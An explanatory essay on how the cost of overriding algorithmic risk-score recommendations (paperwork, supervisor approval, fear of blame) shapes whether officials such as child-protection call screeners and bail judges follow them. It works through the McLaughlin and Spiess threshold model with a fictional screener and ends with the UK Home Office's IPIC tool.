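# How the cost of overriding an algorithm affects whether officials follow its recommendation

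## Recommendations, overrides and the cost of overriding

Courts, child-protection agencies and immigration authorities often give the officials who decide individual cases a statistical forecast and a proposed decision. The official makes the final decision, but if she rejects the proposal, she may have to write down her reasons, get a supervisor to sign, or answer for it later if the case goes badly. She doesn't have to do any of this if she accepts. Economists, psychologists and legal scholars have tried to work out how much of what officials decide is due to these extra demands and how much is due to the forecast itself.

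Ruth, an invented official, answers calls to a county's child-protection hotline and decides which ones an investigator should follow up. A neighbour rings about two children who seem to be alone in a flat most evenings. Ruth's screen shows a score of 16 on a scale from 1 to 20, which a statistical model has computed from the county's records on the family, and the recommendation "investigate". Ruth disagrees because she has phoned the school and learned that the grandmother moved in a month ago and sits with the children, which no county database shows yet. She can send an investigator with one click, but to close the call she must open a second form, pick a reason from a list and write a paragraph supporting it, which takes about ten minutes.

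The 16 is a risk score, which expresses how likely some outcome is (say, that the county will have to take a child into care within two years) but not what anyone should do about it. "Investigate" is a recommendation, a proposed action. An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, so Ruth overrides it if she closes the call. She may do so because the county has left her discretion, or room to decide by her own judgement. What she knows about the grandmother is auxiliary information, a fact available to the official that the algorithm's output doesn't reflect or reflects incorrectly. If the output was wrong about this family, closing the call is a corrective override, though Ruth can't be certain of that when she decides.

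The county can most easily measure adherence, the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the recommendation. This measure doesn't distinguish between reasons for the match, which causes much of the difficulty in studying the subject.

### One score, many recommendations

Someone in Ruth's county chose 15 as the score at which the system recommends an investigation. If the threshold had been 18, the model would still have given the family a 16, but the recommendation would have been to close the call. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes a recommendation as a normative mapping from predictions to actions, and points out that the same predictions are compatible with many different recommendations.

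In Kentucky, for example, court officers scored each arrested person from 0 to 24 on the risk of missing court or being arrested again. In 2011 the legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14, which covered 90% of cases. Judges had previously granted such release in 32% of cases. Albright calculates that, with the same scores, a cut-off of 4 would have matched the existing rate. A cut-off of 2 would in effect have asked judges to set money bail more often than they already did.

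Ruth may think the score is wrong because the model doesn't account for the grandmother. Or she may accept the score of 16 but think it doesn't justify sending a stranger to a family's door, in which case she disagrees with the cutoff of 15. A record that shows only the override doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so override counts are a poor guide to how often the model is wrong.

Albright sorts the ways of combining officials and algorithms into four arrangements, in order of how much rests on the algorithm:

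1. The official decides with no algorithmic information at all.
2. She sees a prediction, such as a risk score, and no recommendation.
3. She sees a prediction and a recommendation, and she still decides.
4. A rule built on the algorithm settles the outcome.

The cost of overriding applies to the third arrangement. Ruth has nothing to override in the first and no power to override in the fourth. The second is less clear-cut because people read recommendations into bare scores, as McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) note in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. For example, a doctor who sees a high predicted risk takes it as advice to order the test. A judge who releases someone with "high risk" on the file may therefore have to explain the decision even if no one recommended detention.

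The third arrangement also varies widely. A Kentucky judge could override by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer on the phone, so that system is close to the second arrangement. If overriding is made difficult enough, the third arrangement works like the fourth, even though the official formally keeps discretion.

### From sentencing guidelines to risk scores

Governments worried about officials' discretion long before they had statistical models. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) describes the dilemma for street-level bureaucrats, political scientists' term for the judges, police officers, teachers and caseworkers who apply public policy to particular people. Rules with fixed consequences make decisions consistent and predictable, while looser standards let officials fit decisions to individual people. The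 public expects both consistency and flexibility, but more of one means less of the other. Legislators who want to curb discretion worry about arbitrary or biased treatment by unelected officials. Defenders of discretion reply that public policies have vague and conflicting goals, that rule-makers don't foresee every case, and that people have a claim to a decision that responds to their own circumstances.

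A sentencing guideline proposes a sentence, and where the guideline is advisory, the judge may impose a different one. Albright treats guidelines as the forerunner of today's algorithmic recommendations because legislatures used them to structure judges' discretion without abolishing it.

The other origin is research on accuracy. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared forecasts by people with forecasts by formula, on matters including academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better. A later meta-analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour put the formulas' average advantage at 10%. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recount this history in *Algorithm Aversion* and define an algorithm as any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting. A paper checklist fits that definition, and several of the tools in use are little more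 than checklists. Kentucky's consisted of yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, with points for each answer, and state staff had fitted it by regression to the state's records. The Public Safety Assessment, which Albright reports is used in more than 40 counties, adds up whole-number weights for nine risk factors. Its makers derived the weights from 750,000 observations. COMPAS, a commercial product, differs from these tools in having hundreds of inputs and workings that outsiders can't inspect. A 2020 survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, found that every US state used some such tool somewhere in its criminal justice system. Findings about officials who receive a nine-item score do not necessarily hold for officials who work with very different software.

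Agencies that adopted these tools hoped for accuracy and for consistency, the old argument against discretion, but few were willing to hand over the decision entirely. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that give a human some role in overseeing government algorithms. He reads them as an attempt to keep the consistency of a formula while having a person catch its errors and attend to the individual. He doubts that this compromise works. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably oversee the algorithms, so the policies end up lending legitimacy to faulty tools. Deviation costs complicate the compromise further. A county that relies on Ruth to catch the model's mistakes, but adds ten minutes of work for each one she acts on, is penalizing her for doing part of her job.

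### What counts as a deviation cost

A deviation cost is any burden the official bears for overriding a recommendation that she would not bear for following it in the same case. Ruth's ten minutes count, less the second it takes to click "investigate". The distress she would feel even without a recommendation if a child came to harm after she closed the call does not count, but anything extra she suffers because she closed the call when the screen showed "investigate" does. McLaughlin and Spiess build their model on this separation. They start with the losses from a wrong decision, which the official and the algorithm's designer weigh alike, and add a loss that only the official feels, and only when she overrides the recommendation and is wrong.

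Because the cost of overriding is defined as a difference between overriding and following, protecting officials who follow the recommendation has the same effect on Ruth's choice as punishing those who don't. A recommendation can protect officials from blame, since they can point to the people who set the cut-off if a case goes wrong. The cost of overriding then rises even though nobody is punished for it. Albright favours this kind of explanation for the behaviour of Kentucky's judges.

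Four kinds of deviation cost recur, and they differ in who imposes them, when the official pays and which overrides they fall on.

| Kind | Who imposes it | When the official pays | One direction only? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effort: extra screens, calls, waiting | Whoever designs the procedure or software, sometimes without meaning to | At every override | Depends on the design; often only for the less usual choice |
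| Explanation: stating a reason that others can read | A legislature, court or agency | At every override | Only where recommendations exist; some schemes recommend in one direction |
| Permission: a supervisor's approval | The agency, through the supervisor | At every request, with a further loss if the supervisor refuses | Often, with approval needed only for the choice the agency thinks dangerous |
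| Blame: criticism, discipline, liability, lost elections | Superiors, courts, the press, voters | Only if the override turns out badly and people notice | Mostly, against overrides that take a visible risk |

Effort, explanation and permission are fixed costs, which an official incurs with every override, right or wrong. Blame is a cost she incurs only if the override turns out badly. McLaughlin and Spiess consider both kinds and find that when an official is certain the recommendation is wrong, a blame cost alone won't deter her from overriding it, but a fixed cost still can. They think the fixed-cost case is less realistic for the settings they mainly have in mind, but acknowledge that it fits a designer who deliberately imposes a cost on every deviation, as with Ruth's form.

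The cost of an override can depend on its direction, as the last column of the table shows. Kentucky recommended release for low and moderate scores and made no recommendation for high ones, so judges there had to give a reason for being harsher than recommended but never for being more lenient. On the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-scoring calls uninvestigated, but not to investigate a low-scoring one. Rule-makers chose the direction in both cases, but when the cost is blame, the direction depends mostly on what other people can see. McLaughlin and Spiess observe that a judge who jails a harmless defendant may escape scrutiny, since no one ever learns how the defendant would have behaved if released. A manager who turns away a good applicant is safe for the same reason, and a doctor who orders a needless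 test may at worst have to deal with an insurer. Blame therefore tends to discourage officials from overriding cautious recommendations more than bold ones.

In practice, the kinds of cost occur together. Ruth's form takes effort and requires an explanation. It also leaves a signed record that an inquiry could retrieve two years later, so it may raise the blame cost of the override. It could conceivably lower that cost instead, if a careful paragraph persuades the inquiry that she acted reasonably. An estimate of "the effect of the form" combines all these effects.

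An official may also face a cost of overriding that no one else imposes. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the extra loss in their model also follows from prospect theory, a standard psychological account of choice under risk, if the official treats the recommended action as her reference point and feels losses relative to it more strongly than gains. Ruth would then dread being wrong more after overriding the screen than after following it, even if no one ever found out, so an agency couldn't remove this cost by abolishing the form. It is a deviation cost by the definition above, since she bears it only for overriding, but it behaves like a blame cost, since it depends on being wrong.

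### Other reasons for following a recommendation

Suppose Ruth sends the investigator after all. The form may have put her off overriding the recommendation, but there are four other explanations, and each would leave the same entry in the county's records.

Ruth may follow a recommendation because she would have made the same decision anyway. If she would have chosen the recommended action in 80 of 100 cases without seeing a recommendation, and the county later measures adherence of 86%, then the score, the recommendation and all the deviation costs together have changed her decisions by a net 6 cases in 100. Adherence can be high simply because someone set the cut-off close to what officials were already doing.

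The score may have persuaded her. A 16 suggests that the county's records hold something she hasn't found, so it is reasonable for her to raise her own estimate of the risk. Agencies buy the tools to inform workers in this way. Persuasion changes her belief about the family, whereas a deviation cost changes only what she does about it. Persuasion also differs from trust in the tool, because a worker can trust the score fully and still close the call. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that risk is only one of the things a hotline worker has to consider, along with recent investigations, available resources and what the caller said.

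Ruth may also follow the recommendation out of inertia. If "investigate" is already ticked when the page loads, she may leave it ticked without weighing the decision. Inertia is similar to an effort cost, but a reasonable way to distinguish them is to ask whether the effect would persist if unticking the box took no more work than leaving it alone. Inertia would persist, while an effort cost would disappear.

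The fourth explanation is automation bias, following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Researchers disagree about how broadly to define it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, which might include an official who follows a recommendation to avoid paperwork. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts a mistake as automation bias only if evidence against the machine was accessible, and errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside its definition too. It draws on aviation research from the 1990s, which defined automation bias as using automated cues as a substitute for looking and checking. This produces errors of commission, acting on a wrong cue, and errors of omission, failing to act because no cue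 came. In a 1992 simulator study of an engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, compared with one quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which she sees it and follows the machine anyway. The weak form is easy to tell from a deviation cost, because Ruth would not have phoned the school. The strong form is harder to tell from a deviation cost, because in both cases Ruth knows about the grandmother and still sends the investigator. An observer with the file, the phone log and the decision could not tell which it was. If Ruth has strong automation bias, she thinks the machine is probably right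 despite what she has found, whereas if she is avoiding a cost, she thinks it is wrong but that saying so isn't worth the trouble.

How common plain deference is among officials remains uncertain. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed public officials who work with algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, a smaller group ignored it, and few deferred to it. This is some evidence against assuming automation bias whenever adherence is high, but it comes from officials' own accounts, and people who defer out of habit may not notice that they do.

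Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect. It means rejecting an algorithm's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. In the first of five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business-school students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model and how each turned out, some made the forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. All then chose whether the model's next ten forecasts or their own would decide their bonus, which was a dollar for each forecast close to the truth. Across the experiments, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Participants made the choice by answering a single question, so rejecting the model had a deviation cost of zero.

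Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They remark that other researchers cite the aversion paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, when it concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err. The result is also limited because participants in that first experiment had to use the model for all ten forecasts or for none. Ruth, by contrast, can follow the score in most cases and depart from it where she knows something relevant. If she is right about the grandmother, her override is not a sign of aversion.

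The kind of question the official faces also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly looked at cockpits and medical diagnosis, where someone could in principle establish the correct answer at the time. Studies of algorithm aversion have mostly used forecasts, where any predictor, human or machine, will sometimes be wrong. Ruth's task, like a bail judge's, is mainly a forecast, so applying the pilots' 75% to a courtroom would require new evidence.

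### Hard cases

If the county required Ruth to write a paragraph whichever way she decides, her workload would go up but her deviation cost would go down, possibly to zero, because the definition counts only the difference between the two choices. Much of that cost could remain, though, if an override takes more work to explain than following the recommendation. "Score of 16, investigated as recommended" takes a few seconds to type, and a supervisor is unlikely to send it back.

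Now suppose Ruth has seen risk scores for years, and the only change is that the word "investigate" now appears underneath. She already had the score, so if she starts following the algorithm more often, a deviation cost seems to be the reason. Albright used this situation in Kentucky, where judges had access to risk levels before the recommendations were introduced. But Ruth also learns from the new word where her superiors would draw the line, and she may think they have good reasons for drawing it there. She could then follow the recommendation more often, even without a deviation cost, because she has changed her mind about the policy but not about the family.

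Or suppose that closing the call takes a supervisor's approval, and the supervisor approves every request. Ruth runs no risk of refusal, but asking still has a fixed cost, because each time she has to find the supervisor, put her case and wait. A perfect approval record may even result from a high cost, if officials ask only when they are sure of the answer. The number of refusals is therefore a bad measure of the cost of getting permission. The requests that nobody made would be more informative, but they leave no record.

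Similarly, a deviation cost can influence Ruth through expectation alone, even if her supervisor has never disciplined anyone. When she decides, she responds to the blame she expects, which may be far more than the county has ever handed out.

### Isolating the cost

To show that a deviation cost alone moved officials towards the recommendation, a researcher has to hold the officials' information fixed and change only that cost.

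Comparing decisions before and after an agency buys a tool can't show why adherence rose, because the score, the recommendation and the override procedure all arrive together. Adding a recommendation to a score that officials already have is a much better test, because it rules out persuasion by the score. Inertia and automation bias could still explain a rise in adherence, though. Earlier research that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise found that automation bias is stronger when a system proposes a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis, so adding a recommendation could raise adherence even if overriding had no cost.

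The cleanest design would keep the score, recommendation and screen layout the same and vary only the effort of overriding. Ruth's county could pick half of all incoming calls at random and waive the override form for them. Persuasion, inertia, automation bias and prior agreement would affect both halves equally, so any difference in adherence would be due to the form.

Even then, requiring Ruth to write a reason may do more than make overriding harder. It may also make her think again and discover that she has no reason to override. She then follows the recommendation because she has changed her mind, not because the extra work has worn her down, and that is arguably a welcome effect. A researcher can separate the two effects by asking Ruth for her own estimate of the risk before she decides and again afterwards. If her decision has changed but her estimate hasn't, the extra work of overriding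 changed the decision.

The information is also hard to hold fixed, because officials gather part of it themselves. If Ruth knows that acting on what she learns will take ten minutes and an argument, she has less reason to phone the school. If she doesn't phone, she never hears about the grandmother and sends the investigator in good faith. In the file this looks like honest agreement with the score, or like the weak form of automation bias. A researcher who compared only what officials knew when they decided would not attribute any of it to the override form.

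## A model of how the cost turns disagreement into compliance

Ruth believes that the grandmother keeps the children safe, but she can't be certain. How sure she has to be before she closes the call depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and how burdensome it is for her to override the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess put these factors into a formal model. With a few additions, the model also shows when an official has reason to pick up the phone.

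### The threshold for an override

The official in the model chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For Ruth, investigating is safe and closing the call is risky. The case is either good (the children are fine) or bad (they are in danger). The loss is c_I if she investigates a family that is fine, c_II if she closes the call on a child in danger, and zero if she decides correctly.

Ruth knows things that the algorithm doesn't, and the algorithm draws on records she hasn't seen. She combines its recommendation with what she knows and arrives at a probability p that the case is bad. Closing the call then has an expected loss of p × c_II, and investigating has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c_I. The two are equal at the threshold

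p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II)

She closes the call if p is at or below this threshold and investigates if p is above it.

Let c_I be 1 and c_II be 3, so that missing a child in danger is as bad as three needless investigations. The threshold is then 0.25. A real child-protection agency would probably set c_II much higher, which would lower the threshold (to 0.01 if c_II were 99), but small numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow.

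A recommendation that persuades Ruth raises her p, whereas a deviation cost moves her threshold without changing p. McLaughlin and Spiess call this shift in the threshold "recommendation-dependent preferences."

### A cost that falls only on mistakes

McLaughlin and Spiess write the blame cost as Δ_II, an added loss for taking the risky action against a safe recommendation in a bad case. The expected loss from closing the call rises to p × (c_II + Δ_II), and the threshold falls to

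c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

With Δ_II = 2, this is 1/6, or about 0.167. Suppose Ruth puts the danger at 0.20. Without the blame cost, the expected loss is 0.6 from closing and 0.8 from investigating, so she closes. With the blame cost, the expected loss from closing rises to 1.0, so she investigates, even though her opinion of the family hasn't changed.

A matching term, Δ_I, applies when an official chooses the safe option against a risky recommendation and turns out to have been too cautious. It raises the threshold to (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I). If the screen showed "close" and Ruth faced a Δ_I of 2 for troubling a blameless family, she would close calls with a danger of up to 0.5.

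When the added loss comes from loss aversion rather than from other people, McLaughlin and Spiess give its size. An official who feels losses relative to the recommended action λ times as strongly as gains behaves as though Δ_II were (λ − 1) × c_II. With λ = 2 and c_II = 3, Δ_II is 3 and the threshold is about 0.143. They also consider an added loss that grows with the risk score, so that it is larger for closing a call scored 20 than for closing one scored 16. If the added loss is 4 times the predicted probability of a bad outcome, the threshold is 0.20 at a predicted probability of 0.25 and 0.167 at 0.5.

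### A cost that falls on every override

McLaughlin and Spiess cover fixed costs, such as Ruth's form, in a short extension to their model. If every override costs k, closing the call has an expected loss of p × c_II + k, and the threshold for overriding a safe recommendation becomes

(c_I − k) / (c_I + c_II)

With losses of 1 and 3, the threshold is (1 − k)/4. It is 0.20 when the fixed cost k is 0.2, and 0.125 when k is 0.5. If k exceeds 1, the threshold is negative, so Ruth never overrides "investigate".

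Under the two formulas, a fixed cost can stop Ruth from overriding even when she is certain, whereas a blame cost can stop her only when she has some doubt. If she is certain that the children are fine, p is 0, so she expects no blame however large Δ_II is, but she still bears the form's fixed cost, k. Avoiding a needless investigation is worth only 1 to her, so if k is greater than 1, she will send an investigator to a family she knows is fine.

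The same form has less effect when the screen says "close". If Ruth knew that a child was in danger, overriding would avoid a loss of 3, so only a fixed cost above 3 would stop her. A form long enough to stop officials from ever overriding "investigate" could therefore still leave many overrides of "close".

### When a supervisor can refuse

McLaughlin and Spiess don't model a supervisor, but an approval rule needs only one more number, the probability v that the supervisor refuses. Ruth pays k to ask. If the supervisor agrees, Ruth closes the call, and if not, she has to investigate as recommended. She gets her way in only a share 1 − v of the requests, so each override that goes through costs her k/(1 − v) in asking. The threshold is

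(c_I − k/(1 − v)) / (c_I + c_II)

With k = 0.2 and v = 0.5, Ruth makes two requests for every override she obtains. The effective fixed cost is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.15, compared with 0.20 when the supervisor always agrees.

The chance of refusal deters Ruth only because a refusal wastes the effort of asking or is unpleasant. If asking took no effort and refusals didn't bother her, she would ask at any danger up to 0.25, because a refusal would leave her no worse off than following the recommendation would. If each refusal causes embarrassment equal to 0.2, in addition to the wasted effort, the threshold falls further, to 0.10.

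The formula assumes that the supervisor refuses sound and mistaken requests equally often. A supervisor who could tell them apart would have nearly the opposite effect. If the supervisor refused every mistaken request and no others, Ruth could ask without risking harm to a child, and with k = 0.2 Ruth would ask at any p up to 0.8. Whether an approval rule reduces requests therefore depends on how well the supervisor judges them as well as how often she refuses.

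### Whether to look for information

The official in McLaughlin and Spiess's model gets her information without any effort, but Ruth had to phone the school for hers. We can use the same losses to work out whether the call was worth making.

The screen shows "investigate", and before phoning anyone, Ruth puts the probability of danger at 0.4. That is too high for her to override the recommendation even without a deviation cost, so she would follow it, with an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Suppose a phone call would reveal the truth. She would then close the case if the family is fine, which has a 60% chance, and investigate otherwise, so she would never be wrong. The phone call is worth 0.6 to her because it would eliminate her expected loss.

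With a fixed cost of 0.5, she still closes the call whenever she learns that the family is fine, but each override adds 0.5 to her loss. Her expected loss after checking is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the check reduces her expected loss by only 0.3. With a blame cost, the check still reduces it by 0.6, because she overrides only when she is certain and so expects no blame.

If the phone call takes effort worth 0.1, she makes it under either cost, but if it takes 0.4, she makes it only under the blame cost. A fixed cost thus discourages laborious checks before it discourages easy ones, so how much the form changes an official's decisions should depend a good deal on how quickly she can get the facts.

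The table gives the results of the same calculation for the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Highest danger at which Ruth overrides "investigate" | Does she override, or ask to, when certain that the family is fine? | Value of a conclusive check at a belief of 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deviation cost | 0.25 | Yes | 0.60 |
| Blame cost of 2 | 0.167 | Yes | 0.60 |
| Fixed cost of 0.2 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.48 |
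| Fixed cost of 0.5 | 0.125 | Yes | 0.30 |
| Fixed cost of 0.2, half of requests refused | 0.15 | Yes | 0.18 |
| Fixed cost above 1 | None | No | 0 |

The approval rule changes the threshold only moderately, but it removes most of the value of checking because half of what Ruth finds out goes unused. If the fixed cost is above 1, she has no reason to check anything.

The difference in checking also matters for anyone trying to infer the cost from the records. A fixed cost of 0.2 and a blame cost of 1 both put the threshold at 0.20, so officials with the same information would make the same decisions under either. But they wouldn't always gather the same information. A conclusive check that takes effort worth 0.5 is worth making under the blame cost but not under the fixed cost.

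Blame leaves the incentive to check intact only if the check settles the question. If Ruth's starting belief of 0.4 is accurate, 40 of every 100 calls involve a child in danger and 60 do not. The school gives a reassuring answer about all 60 safe families, but also about 15 of the 40 others. After a reassuring answer, the probability of danger is therefore 15 in 75, or 0.20. Without a deviation cost, Ruth would close the call on that evidence, and phoning the school would be worth 0.15 per case. With a blame cost of 2, she would investigate whatever the school said, so phoning would be worth nothing to her. Officials can rarely obtain proof that a child is safe, so blame probably reduces checking more in practice than in the table.

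However, a blame cost can also make a conclusive check more attractive. At a belief of 0.20 and with no deviation cost, Ruth closes the call with an expected loss of 0.6, so certainty would save her 0.6. With the blame cost of 2, she investigates instead, with an expected loss of 0.8, so certainty would save her 0.8. She may therefore look for good evidence because she fears blame, if such evidence is available.

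### What compliance costs the agency

McLaughlin and Spiess prove in Proposition 1 that, for a fixed recommendation rule, adherence to each recommendation never falls, and may rise, as the blame cost of overriding it grows. This is because the blame cost moves the official's threshold for overriding toward compliance without changing what she believes. As the blame costs grow without limit, the probability of a mistaken override goes to zero, and the official overrides only when she is sure the recommendation is wrong.

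Under Proposition 2, the designer's expected loss never falls, and may rise, as the added loss grows, even though an agency might take the disappearance of bad overrides as a success. The harm comes from cases between the old threshold and the new one, which with Δ_II = 2 are those where the official puts the danger between 0.167 and 0.25. At 0.20, for example, she investigates, and the agency's expected loss is 0.8, which is 0.2 more than if she had closed the call.

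An example from the paper illustrates the size of the effect. The official and the algorithm each hold a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Neither sees the other's number, and the case is bad if the two add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends the safe action when its own number is above one half. With losses of 1 and 3, an official working alone has an expected loss of 0.375 per case. If overriding is free, the recommendation halves this loss to 0.1875, and she follows 87.5% of the safe recommendations. A blame cost of 2 raises that share to 91.7% and the expected loss to 0.191. An unlimited blame cost makes her follow every safe recommendation but raises the loss only to 0.219, so the agency loses a sixth of the benefit it would get from the algorithm if overriding were free.

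The result is so mild because the algorithm's information in this example is as good as the official's. By Proposition 2, a recommendation can also be worse than none when the algorithm's information is much worse. For example, Ruth might receive 100 calls and correctly estimate the probability of danger at 0.2 in 50 of them and at 0.9 in the rest. By herself, she closes the first 50 and investigates the others, for a total expected loss of 35. The county then installs a worthless tool that recommends "investigate" for a random half of the calls. Ruth knows that the tool is worthless, so her beliefs don't change, but she faces a blame cost of 2 if she closes a call against its advice. She therefore investigates 25 families whose calls she would have closed, and the total expected loss rises to 40.

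This county could avoid the harm by never recommending "investigate". But McLaughlin and Spiess show that if the added losses are very large in both directions and the algorithm's information is poor, every possible recommendation rule does worse than giving no recommendation. Without a deviation cost, this can't happen to an official who reads recommendations correctly, because she can ignore a useless one.

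They add that the effect should be strongest for the hardest decisions, since an official who is likely to be wrong whatever she does may simply follow the algorithm. For the same reason, they expect officials with less experience or less knowledge of the case to comply more, and they mention studies in social services and health care that found similar patterns. Those patterns are weak evidence for a deviation cost because novices also have more to learn from the recommendation.

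Both propositions carry over to fixed costs, which move the thresholds in the same direction. For a single case with given information, the harm to the agency is then never more than k, because Ruth complies only when an override would have gained less than that. The larger harm may come from the checks she doesn't make, which the propositions leave out. In the call where her starting belief is 0.4 and a check takes 0.4 in effort, a fixed cost of 0.5 leads her to skip the check and investigate, which is the right decision given what she knows. Without the form, she would have phoned, learned the truth and avoided an expected loss of 0.6, for a net gain of 0.2 after subtracting her effort. The county also pays for the time its staff spend completing forms. In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, the designer doesn't count the official's personal losses, though they mention a variant that includes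 them.

### The premises

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the official weighs the two mistakes as the agency does. They acknowledge that if she doesn't, pushing her towards the recommendation may improve decisions. They also assume that she cares about the mistakes as strongly as the agency does. A cost of 0.2 deters few overrides by an official who feels a needless investigation as a full loss of 1. If Ruth is tired or indifferent and feels only a tenth of the agency's losses, c_I is 0.1 to her and c_II is 0.3. Her threshold is still 0.25 when overriding is free, so she seems to share the agency's goals. But the form's cost of 0.2 is now twice what she would gain from a correct override, so she never overrides "investigate". A blame cost of 2 would lower her threshold to about 0.04. Ten minutes of paperwork could have very different effects in two offices with the same rules.

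A follow-up paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), drops the assumption of shared goals. It allows, for instance, for a manager who prefers to hire people he gets along with. It considers what the official would do in each case under each possible recommendation, and assumes only that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the action it proposes. This assumption is much weaker, though it still rules out an official who releases a defendant out of irritation at being told to detain him. The framework therefore no longer identifies why people comply, since a deviation cost, persuasion and inertia all fit it equally well.

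In an online experiment testing the approach, each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with one of several recommendation algorithms, assigned at random. Participants did best with an algorithm that assumed people comply selectively, when they are uncertain. They outperformed both unassisted people and every algorithm working alone. The threshold model predicts selective compliance because a modest cost changes only decisions close to the threshold. However, persuasion would produce the same pattern, and hypothetical hiring has none of the consequences that an official may fear.

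The original model also assumes that the official knows how the algorithm produces its recommendations and how they relate to outcomes, so she draws the right conclusion from "investigate". Few hotline workers know this much. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an official might, for example, think the algorithm recommends what it would do if it decided alone. In their example with the two numbers, she would think that "safe" means a machine number above 0.25, when the designer has set the cut-off at 0.5. She would underestimate the danger and, if overriding were free, would take the risky action in some cases where the true danger is as high as 0.375. In this example, a blame cost of 2 exactly cancels her mistake, so Proposition 2 doesn't hold for officials who misread the recommendation.

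Experience doesn't necessarily correct such beliefs. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe a theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision-maker sees how a case turns out only if she acts. Even if she reasons well, she may never learn how good the machine is and may keep overruling it indefinitely. They also report a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.8%. The overrides did raise profitability for products in their growth stage, about which the tool had little data, so some of them used real information. But the average loss could not have happened if the merchants had held correct beliefs and shared the firm's goals.

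In their own model, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume nothing about why people override. The decision-maker follows the algorithm with a fixed probability and otherwise reverts to her previous practice. They study sequences of decisions, such as the treatment of a patient over several days, and prove that even rare departures can make the outcome arbitrarily worse than following either the algorithm or the old practice throughout. For instance, a recommendation to wait may be sound only if the doctor later follows the recommendation to act. McLaughlin and Spiess's model leaves out this danger because their official makes a single decision. Their conclusion that deterring overrides wastes information is therefore more secure for isolated decisions than for sequences in which each decision affects the next.

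Ruth must also know the cost of an override. She learns the length of the form the first time she fills it in, but inquiries are rare and she may never have seen one. If she weighs losses by their probability, a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 after a bad override deters her as much as a certain loss of 2. If she believes the chance is one in five, her blame cost rises to 4 and her threshold falls from 0.167 to 0.125. Staff in two counties with identical rules could therefore follow the algorithm at different rates because they have heard different stories about the last inquiry.

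## Having to give reasons

In the model, a single number, k, represents Ruth's form. But having to write down her reasons has several effects, which deter different overrides. It takes up her time, forces her to find a reason that someone else will accept, leaves a record and may make her think again.

The time is a fixed cost, so it deters overrides that would gain little, including sound ones.

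Some overrides are easier to justify in writing than others. In the grandmother's case, Ruth can easily explain her reason, because she can name the school and the person she spoke to. Suppose that in another case she doubts the report because the caller sounded more interested in a quarrel over parking than in the children. Having taken thousands of calls, she puts the probability of danger at 0.1, the same as for the family with the grandmother. The losses are 1 and 3 in both cases. If the cost of writing a paragraph about the school is 0.2, her threshold is 0.20, so she closes that call. If the cost of writing an acceptable paragraph about the caller's tone is 0.7, her threshold is 0.075, so she investigates.

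Requiring officials to give reasons favours overrides that are easy to put into words. This will remove some bad overrides, because facts that a reader can check are often better grounds than impressions. But it also deters experienced workers whose impressions are usually right, and does little to deter careless ones who know the stock phrases. Judges in Kentucky could satisfy the requirement with a word or two.

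A written record of her reasons can increase the blame Ruth risks by overriding the algorithm, or reduce it if the reasons are good enough. Having to write one therefore deters her mainly when her evidence is weak, though some of the overrides it prevents would still be worth making.

If having to give reasons makes officials think again, it should mostly remove weak overrides. Ruth may even ring the school to have something to write. But this depends on her still having an open mind when she starts, because someone who has already decided may look only for evidence that supports the decision.

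### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to choose which migrants' cases its staff should look at next and what action they should consider. IPIC consists of "business rules" that include or exclude records meeting certain conditions. Managers can narrow the resulting pool, and staff receive the cases in order of priority. According to the Home Office, IPIC was not trained on data, so it is closer to a checklist than a statistical model.

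*Automating the hostile environment*, an October 2024 analysis by the British campaign group Privacy International, reports that officials have to explain rejecting an algorithm's recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International spent a year filing freedom of information requests before the Home Office released redacted user guides and training materials.

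The Guardian described the steps for responding to a recommendation in November 2024, after seeing the manuals for the Home Office's system. An official who rejects a recommendation ticks boxes for her reasons and writes an explanation. She accepts one by clicking a single button and confirming that she has updated the case on the Home Office's other systems.

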